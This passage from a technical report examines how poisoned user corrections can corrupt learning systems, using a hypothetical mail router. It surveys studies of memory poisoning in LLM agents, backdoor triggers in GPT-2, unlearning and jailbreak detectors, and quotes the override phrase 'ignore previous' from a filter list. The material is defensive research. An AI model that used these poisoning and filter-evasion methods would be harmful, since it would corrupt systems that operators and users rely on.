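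Wang and colleagues leave attacks on particular inputs to future work, so even Slab's good results don't show that it would stop someone who only wanted to misroute Kestrel mail.

### Language models as validators

A validator built on a language model trained on a large amount of text can use knowledge that is missing from a system's own data. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes such a validator for Wikidata, a public database of facts that anyone can edit. The system converts each edit into text, and a version of BERT trained on many languages estimates the chance that the edit is vandalism. A second model combines this estimate with information about the editor, such as the age of the account.

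On three months of edits, the combined system ranked a random bad edit above a random good one 92.4% of the time. To catch 99% of the vandalism, reviewers would have to read 29% of the edits, down from 55% with the system then in use. A model that used only the content did about as well as one that used only the editor and other details of the edit. The combined system was still biased against anonymous editors. On a measure of disparity where 1 means equal treatment, it scored 4.43, compared with 2.07 for the content-only model.

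The researchers trained the system on whether other editors had reversed an edit, so it predicts whether editors will reverse an edit rather than whether the edit is false. The two often coincide, but a plausible lie that nobody noticed would count as a good edit in the training data. An independent expert's labels for 755 edits gave similar results, which is reassuring about overall accuracy.

Other systems screen what a language model stores in its memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gate that first checks for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous" and "refer", then uses a language model if needed, and finally requires a high trust score before storing anything. The phrase list could flag an honest explanation like "Kestrel refers to our monitoring product" and miss a false one like "Kestrel is our yearly payment plan".

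*Membrane* (2026) tests a guard that builds memories from feedback and uses them to decide which requests a language model should refuse. The researchers falsified up to 20% of the feedback. When the false feedback marked harmless requests as unsafe, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When it marked harmful requests as safe, the share that got through rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. A critic checked memories as the guard retrieved them, but it removed only 33% to 40% of the poisoned ones it checked, so most of the protection came from the guard seldom retrieving poisoned memories.

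*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that using a language model as a judge gave almost no protection against fabricated evidence. The study tested agents that turn records of past experience into general policies. In one attack, the researchers replaced some of an agent's real records with invented ones that supported a bad policy. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then behaved as the attacker wanted on 66.2% of the test questions it had previously handled properly. Adding the judge lowered this to 65.3%. A keyword filter made no difference, and the best of the five defences lowered it only to 60.7%.

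In another attack, the agent lost the context that showed where the lesson applied. Every record was true, so checking the records for truth wouldn't have helped. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time without a defence and 69.5% with the judge. These are controlled tests on artificial scenarios, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed in deployed systems, but they are good evidence that plausible text can get past a judge that is given only the text.

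### Why novelty is hard to check

These failures share a cause, which can be set out as an argument:

1. A correction is most valuable when it departs from what the model already knows.
2. A validator judges a correction by what is already known.
3. A plausible lie about something new can fit existing knowledge as well as the truth does, or better.
4. Therefore, a validator can't by itself reliably separate true novelty from a plausible lie.

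However good its algorithm, a validator can't always tell from old data whether a correction about something new is true. Suppose two companies have identical mail, routers and validators, and both launch a product called Kestrel on the same day. At the first company it monitors servers, and at the second it is a yearly payment plan. A worker at each company submits the correction "Kestrel monitors servers". Because the validators have the same information, they must treat the two corrections alike, although only the first is true. If they accept the correction, the second company's router learns something false, but if they reject it, the first company's router doesn't learn what Kestrel is.

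The first premise has exceptions, because many useful corrections fix ordinary mistakes about familiar things. If a router sends an obvious invoice to the outage team, a validator that has processed thousands of invoices can classify the correction as sensible. The argument is strongest for new terms and recently changed facts.

The second premise is weaker when the validator can recognize more than the classifier. A large language model might recognize most of Nashville's streets, including many that are new to CitySpec. Fewer corrections would then be new to the validator, but a product launched after the language model was trained would still be new to both the validator and the classifier.

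Validators are still worth having because they can stop gibberish, false labels on familiar phrases and crude attacks, which forces an attacker to write something plausible. To tell whether a plausible correction is true, the system needs information that differs between the two companies.

### Independent users, outside records and reviewers

Other users can supply that information. At the first company, honest workers who have used Kestrel will say it monitors servers, and at the second they will say it is a payment plan. Asking another user is therefore much more useful than running the validator again. But this only helps if the users are independent, since shared misunderstandings and compromised accounts can both produce false agreement.

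Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a strict rule for language models that act on what they remember. The system records each item's source when it arrives, because a later summary can make a stranger's claim look like the model's own note. An item from an untrusted source can't trigger a consequential action unless at least two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific action. Repeated copies don't count as support. The rule depends on recording sources correctly and identifying which are independent. It would also slow the router down in Kestrel's first hours, when only one worker may know anything about the product.

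Checking a correction against outside records can be faster. The router could look up Kestrel in the company's product catalogue, and CitySpec could compare a clarification with the published text of the rule. That comparison would catch the truck company's false time, which all of CitySpec's own checks would probably miss.

However, a record may be out of date on launch day, or an attacker may be able to edit it. In 2017, somebody changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria to list the pop song "Despacito" as the national anthem. The entry was well formed, and a song title is the right type of value for an anthem. According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, iPhone users who asked for the anthem then got that answer, because the phone's assistant relied on Wikidata.

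Human review has a similar limitation. A reviewer who has never heard of Kestrel knows little more than the validator does, so the operator should send the correction to someone who can check with the product team. Even accurate labels don't prevent every attack. Wang and colleagues analysed a defence in which a trusted annotator labels every example the attacker supplies. They found that, depending on the data, this defence could make the attack impossible or hardly slow it down. It can fail because the attacker still chooses the examples. The reviewer therefore has to consider both whether a mail's label is correct and what the router would learn from it.

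Reviewers should read accepted corrections about new terms as well as rejected corrections, because a validator's approval is least reliable for new terms. Suppose 1,000 corrections include 20 malicious ones, and a validator rejects 79% of malicious corrections and 3% of honest ones, close to the rates Chen and colleagues reported for CitySpec. The validator would reject about 16 malicious corrections and 29 honest ones. A reviewer who read only the rejected corrections could restore the 29 honest ones but would miss the four malicious ones that passed, which would probably be the best written.

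## Limiting and undoing the damage of an accepted correction

A validator that accepts true corrections about a new product will also accept some plausible lies about it. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how far a bad correction can spread and how to remove it once someone notices. Most limits also slow the spread of true corrections.

### Keeping a correction local

Until other users confirm a correction, a system can apply it only for the user who made it. CitySpec's session memory works roughly this way, with a validator in place of the other users. A false clarification then affects only the work of the person who typed it. This does not protect against the truck company, which wanted a false entry in its own rule.

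For a mail router, it makes more sense to limit a correction to one organisation. Suppose a vendor runs the same router for many companies, and Kestrel is a server monitor at one company but a payment plan at another. If each company's corrections apply only to its own mail, the router can send Kestrel mail to the right place at both, and an attacker with an account at one company can't affect the others.

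When a correction affects only the company that made it, fifty companies that buy the same new product must each discover and correct the same errors. This limit also does not protect a company from harmful corrections by its own staff.

### Twenty false corrections about Kestrel

Suppose four honest support workers each correctly label one email about Kestrel "outage", and a dishonest colleague labels 20 reports of Kestrel outages "billing". The classifier has no earlier data on the word "Kestrel", and the two labels stay equally common overall.

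Robinson's count formula, with his suggested starting values, gives the word a score of 4.5/5, or 0.90, from the honest corrections alone. Adding the 20 false ones lowers the score to 4.5/25, or 0.18, so the router treats the word as good evidence of a billing question.

A cap of one correction per account for each new term would reduce the dishonest worker's 20 corrections to one, and the score would be 4.5/6, or 0.75. Alternatively, the router could ignore a label for a new term until three independent accounts have given it. This would exclude only the dishonest worker's label, so the score would stay at 0.90.

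The table compares these rules in two other cases. In one, the attacker controls 20 accounts and sends one false correction from each. In the other, nobody attacks, but only the specialist has handled Kestrel mail and has correctly marked 24 outages.

| Rule | One account sends 20 false corrections | 20 fake accounts send one each | Only the specialist sends corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
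| One correction per account | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Three accounts must agree | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The fake accounts defeat both rules. Three would be enough to satisfy the agreement rule, and each could then send unlimited false corrections. Using both rules together would prevent that, since three fake accounts could then lower the score only to 4.5/8, or 0.56.

The last column shows the agreement rule's drawback. The router learns nothing from the specialist until two colleagues have seen the same product and agreed with her.

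These rules give more protection when it is harder for an attacker to get additional accounts. At a company where each account belongs to a known employee, an attacker would have to compromise 20 people's accounts. At a public webmail provider like the one Ramachandran and colleagues studied, where spammers voted through compromised accounts, requiring three accounts to agree would give very little protection. The provider could instead count something scarcer, such as paying organisations, but then honest users who don't belong to one would have no say.

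### Delaying and testing shared updates

An operator can also hold corrections for a few days before they change the shared model. If 30 Kestrel outage reports arrive each day and the router misroutes them all until it learns the name, a five-day delay means 150 misrouted reports. But the delay also gives the operator five days to notice that a single account sent 20 similar corrections.

Delaying corrections is of little use unless someone reviews them in the meantime. In Margiotta and colleagues' model, batching alone gave little protection.

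The operator can use the delay to test the new version on a fixed set of trusted examples and cancel the release if it does worse than the old one. Nelson and colleagues' RONI defence tests one message at a time, but this test measures the combined effect of all the waiting corrections, so it can catch damage from corrections that are harmless individually.

The damage can still leave the overall score almost unchanged. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 mails, of which ten report Kestrel outages. An update that misroutes all ten lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and small improvements elsewhere could offset that. The operator needs a separate score for Kestrel and for any other term that appears often in the waiting corrections.

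As with RONI, the test set also needs Kestrel examples, and they should come from people the operator has reason to trust, such as the product team. If the operator copies them from the queue of user corrections, a false correction could end up in the test set, which would bias the test toward the poisoned model.

### What a certificate guarantees

These limits make an attack harder but don't establish how much damage it could still do. A robustness certificate is a mathematical upper bound on that damage. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general way to compute one for an attacker who watches an online learner and adapts to it. Earlier certificates applied only if the attacker had to choose all the poisoned data before training began.

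In their setup, the model has parameters *θ*, which it updates after each example *z*. With a fixed probability *ε*, the attacker chooses the example from a restricted set. Otherwise, it is drawn at random from the honest data. The attacker can see every past update and wants to maximize the long-run average of some loss ℓ(*θ*), such as the error on a chosen kind of input.

The main theorem holds for any function *λ* that assigns a number to each state of the model:

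long-run average loss ≤ the maximum, over every *θ* and permitted *z*, of ℓ(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ*′)] − *λ*(*θ*)

Here *θ*′ is the model after the next update, and E is the average over whether that update is honest or poisoned. The bound holds because the changes in *λ* average out to zero once the process has settled into a steady pattern. Adding them to the loss therefore doesn't alter its average, and an average can't exceed the largest possible value.

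Suppose the router keeps a running estimate *θ* of how urgent Kestrel mail is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and moves it a fraction *η* of the way towards each user's rating. Honest ratings average 0. An attacker supplies 5% of the ratings and wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so ℓ(*θ*) = *θ*. If *λ*(*θ*) = *θ*/*η* and the attacker's rating is *z*, the expected change in *λ* after an update is 0.05*z* − *θ*. Adding the loss *θ* leaves 0.05*z*, which is at most 0.05 because *z* can't exceed 1. The estimate therefore can't average more than 0.05 in the long run, however the attacker times the ratings.

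A useful *λ* is much harder to find for most models. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and they left deep networks to future work. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image categories, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, and the losses their attacks caused were always below the certified bound. They also used the certificates to choose settings, such as the size of each update, that gave both a low loss on clean data and a low bound under attack.

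A ServiceNow blog post about this research, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, says that the framework can protect the reward models used to train language models. The paper's evidence for this comes only from a linear reward model that scored text using features from BERT, whereas large reward models are usually deep networks throughout.

A fixed *ε* describes a steady minority of dishonest users better than it describes 20 fake accounts that all act on the day Kestrel launches. The long-run average error can be low even if the router is useless for a week. If the operator assumes that 5% of all corrections are malicious, but only 1% of mail is about Kestrel, the attacker could supply most of what the router learns about Kestrel. A certificate for Kestrel mail would need its own estimate of *ε*, and the operator would have to know what honest Kestrel mail looks like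 before much of it had arrived.

### Taking a correction back

Deleting an entry from a feedback memory stops the system from retrieving it, but the system can still use anything derived from it, such as the bank classifier's record of confused categories. The operator has to find and rebuild that derived data too.

With word counts, the operator can subtract the 20 false "billing" labels, which returns the "Kestrel" score from 0.18 to exactly 0.90. This is enough only if the false labels didn't lead to others. A router that treats uncorrected predictions as confirmed might wrongly label 30 more outage reports "billing" during the attack and train on them. Subtracting only the attacker's 20 labels would then leave the score at 4.5/35, or 0.13, so the operator also has to remove the labels the router produced while it was poisoned.

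For a linear classifier or a neural network, the operator has to restore an earlier copy of the model and replay the clean corrections. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld) notes that retraining from scratch without a user's data fully removes its influence but takes a lot of computation. Saving copies more often reduces the computation because there are fewer corrections to replay. The operator also has to keep older copies, since an attack like Pang and colleagues' may begin long before accuracy drops.

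Replay also depends on the operator finding all the poison. If the operator finds only 16 of the 20 false Kestrel labels, or 80%, four remain against the four honest ones, and the resulting score of 0.50 gives the router no basis for classifying Kestrel mail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a similar problem in neural networks. When an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the same behaviour again from the unidentified examples.

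An attacker can exploit users' right to delete their data. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds examples whose effects nearly cancel out, then requests the deletion of some so that the rest take effect. The experiments used images, but the same arithmetic applies to Kestrel. Suppose the attacker sends 20 false "billing" labels and 20 true "outage" labels. Together with the four honest corrections, these produce a score of 0.54, which doesn't look badly wrong. If the attacker then withdraws the true labels, the score falls to 0.18. The operator can reduce this risk by running the release test after deletions as well as additions, and by removing all of an account's corrections when its owner asks to withdraw any.

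### Removing poison from neural weights

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each one the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In one attack on GPT-2, poisoned reviews taught it to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a review contained a particular word, such as "Disney".

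None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. The simplest, which continues training on the clean data, worked fairly well against an attack on the image classifier's overall accuracy, raising it from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones, so moving the weights back takes more training. They also move the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more clean training does little to reverse the change.

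Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) are more optimistic in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They tested a defence on language models that attackers had poisoned during fine-tuning, so that the models wrote summaries with reversed sentiment, toxic language, false facts or social bias. The defence first estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model and selects the top 20%, which contained 87% to 89% of the poison. It then checks those examples for suspicious content, such as a negative summary of a positive document. Finally, it applies gradient ascent to the examples that failed the check, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at reproducing them.

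The process removed the behaviour planted by the attacker in 85.3% of cases on average, or 78% to 82% when the attacker had tried to evade the defence. Summary quality barely changed, and the process used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining.

Pawelczyk and colleagues had also tried gradient ascent, which reduced their image classifier to random guessing when used against the attack on overall accuracy. The results may differ because Thota and Nilizadeh applied the method more carefully, taking at most 50 small steps and returning to an earlier version of the model if the summaries got noticeably worse. They were also undoing a short period of fine-tuning, whereas the image classifier had been trained entirely on the poisoned dataset. *MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on image classifiers, found that success varied greatly with the type of attack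 and its setting, even when the operator knew which examples were poisoned.

When an operator knows only some of the poisoned examples, unlearning can sometimes work better than retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known bad examples, removed one attack when only 10% of the poison was known. Every poisoned example in that attack used the same hidden trigger, so a few examples probably revealed the weights responsible for the whole attack. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as degrading rapidly once the operator knows less than 80% of the poison.

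For the router, the evidence favours retraining from a clean copy. Its model is small enough to make that practical, and unlearning would still leave some risk. Thota and Nilizadeh's content checks would also be hard to transfer, because they mostly compare a summary with its source document. A Kestrel outage report with a false "billing" label has no source document to check the label against.

### What the operator has to record

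An operator can't undo a correction without the right records, and has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong. For each correction, the log needs:

- the text as the classifier received it, the label it predicted and the label the user gave
- the account and organisation that sent the correction, and the time
- the checks it passed, and the scope in which it applied
- the version of the model before and after the update
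- any summaries, rules or automatic labels that the system derived from it.

The operator needs to record which account submitted each correction to enforce a cap, and the correction's text to subtract its word counts. Replay also requires the exact order of the corrections. For a neural network, the operator should also save the training settings and the random numbers used to shuffle the examples.

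The log contains customers' mail, which the company may otherwise have no reason to keep and which some customers may have the right to delete. If the company deletes a message but keeps the model that learned from it, it may later be unable to subtract or replay that correction accurately. It is therefore safest to remove the correction's influence before deleting the message.

### The cost of not learning

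An operator could avoid these problems by never updating the classifier, but it can then become less accurate as its inputs change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in classifiers that detect jailbreak prompts, using data from ten months of 2023 that contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained only on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later, it missed 5.5% because people had moved on to newer jailbreaks.

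Weekly retraining largely solved the problem. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. People other than the users labelled the first month of data, and after that the detector trained on its own predictions. Retraining every week on correct human labels gave the same result.

This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could recognise most new ones by their similarity to old ones. It worked less well when the human labels covered only the first week. In that case, at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 95.5% for a detector that never updated. On two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced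 harmful answers.

The data also made the task easier than it might be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that used votes on a website to estimate which published prompts people would choose. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. An attacker who did know could submit prompts that the detector was likely to mislabel, and the detector would then train on those wrong labels.

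Self-training would make the router more confident in its error, because it would be training on its own first guess that Kestrel mail was "billing". It needs a label from somebody who knows what the product does. Instead of relying on users, the company could pay trusted staff to label a sample of mail every week. This would rule out false corrections from outsiders, but the router would keep misrouting Kestrel mail until the next sample, and a small sample might not include any.

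A fixed router cannot be poisoned through corrections, but users can still evade it. The customer who disguised a billing complaint as an outage could use the same words every month, and the support staff could not stop the trick by correcting the router.
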